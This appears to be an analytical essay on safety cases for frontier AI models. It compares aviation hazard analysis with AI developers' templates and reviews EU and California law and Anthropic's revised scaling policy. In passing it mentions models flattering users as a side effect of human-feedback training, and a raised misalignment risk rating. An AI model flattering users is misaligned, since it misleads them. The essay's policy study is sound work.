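Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety engineers at the University of York, where AMLAS was also developed, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. In the 2024 templates, the developer finishes a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found no problem serious enough to prevent release. Aircraft engineers also test an engine, for example by simulating bird strikes, but they call it safe because of decisions they made throughout its design to make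 injuries less likely.

Feakins and colleagues propose that developers start from a list of hazards, eliminate those they can, reduce the rest, and record who accepts the remaining risk. They sketch this process for the hazard of a model helping with weapons. The model picks up dangerous knowledge from its training text, and the developer can't remove all of that knowledge because there is too much text. So the developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse, and adds a second kind of safety training because the first is imperfect. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as the flattery of users that human feedback can produce.

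A safety case written this way lets the assessor question specific decisions, such as why the developer kept a particular set of virology papers and who decided that a second layer of training was enough. The assessor can't learn either from a score on the finished model.

Feakins and colleagues' criticism of details is more mixed. They are right that Goemans and colleagues give evidence for the claim about new kinds of attack but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They also object to Clymer and colleagues' proposal that outside experts should write a "risk case" against each system, for the regulator to read alongside the developer's safety case, pointing out that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. But those risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, so their rejection is weak evidence against having both.

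The main criticism applies more to the 2024 templates than to Anthropic's 2026 documents, which include evidence from training and a review before the company uses a model internally. But most of that evidence comes from looking for faults in a model that Anthropic had already decided to build.

The AI researchers have a good defence. Goemans and colleagues had read the older literature and found that its basic method doesn't necessarily transfer. Hazard analysis works best when engineers have decades of accidents to learn from and a list of conditions to go through. For a frontier model, nobody can be sure that the list of hazards is complete. There is also no agreed risk target from which to derive requirements for the parts, and Feakins and colleagues accept that this is among the biggest obstacles. They expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for these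 models too.

They note that if a model has even a tiny chance of ending human civilisation, the severity seems infinite. They suggest the ALARP principle, under which a developer can stop adding safeguards once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate, and the developer could never stop. Somebody still has to put a finite value on the worst outcome before a developer can use ALARP to decide when to stop.

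Hazards are also hard to eliminate by design when they come from the same ability as the benefits. A model that finds software flaws for maintainers will also find them for attackers. That leaves the developer with safeguards and access restrictions, and the choice between them comes late in development, whichever method the safety case follows.

### Does the structure help anyone think?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety cases are useful here at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, he argues that they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that writing one makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Leveson has a similar worry, that people who have to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists of evidence about risk, collected throughout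 development, and that Greenblatt is describing a bad one.

Bad safety cases are common. BAE Systems gave its safety case for the Nimrod aircraft all the usual structure but still missed the danger that killed 14 men. A developer racing to release its next model has more reason than BAE Systems had to conclude that its system is safe.

The structure does seem to help readers, though. The LessWrong post used Anthropic's numbered claims to show that most of them depended on one. That dependence would have been much easier to miss in 186 pages of unstructured prose. Goemans and colleagues similarly argue that their template makes explicit an argument developers were already relying on, so that people can disagree with a particular step.

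So Greenblatt may be right about writers but wrong about readers. To help settle this, researchers could plant flaws in models, give one group of reviewers the evidence as a structured case and another group the same evidence as a plain file, and count the flaws each group finds.

### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its AI Act applies extra duties to the most capable general-purpose models, and most large developers have signed the code of practice that explains how to meet them. By the time a signatory releases such a model in Europe, it must give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what safety margins it has allowed. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, which are in effect its defeaters. Signatories must also use independent evaluators, with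 some exceptions.

The AI Office receives the report but doesn't have to approve it before release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can require them to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that hasn't signed must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state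 regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own written safety frameworks, which they may change if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or let California block a release. Anthropic lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary policy, so a promise that appears only in that policy may have no legal force. The law's computing threshold is another weakness, because it excludes developers that reach the same abilities, with the same hazards, using less computing.

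### When a case fails

An aircraft manufacturer that can't make its safety case doesn't get a certificate, but if a frontier developer in the United States can't make one, the consequences depend mostly on what the company has promised to do.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with a version that dropped the unilateral commitment to pause and introduced the risk reports. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

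The company argued that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. This may be true. No single aircraft manufacturer has to consider that argument, because an aviation authority holds all manufacturers to the same rules and can ground every operator's aircraft of the same type. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that many people had made important decisions relying on the old promises. A commitment that a company could withdraw as the threshold approached was also weaker evidence of safety than it looked, and an assessor should remember this when weighing the current commitments.

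In August, the rating for misalignment went up. According to Axios, the risk report showed that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos, but was not slowing development broadly. Its policy did not require it to withhold the model or slow development. If it had concluded that the risk was high, it would have had to decide what a failed safety case means when it already had a finished model and its competitors were about to release theirs.
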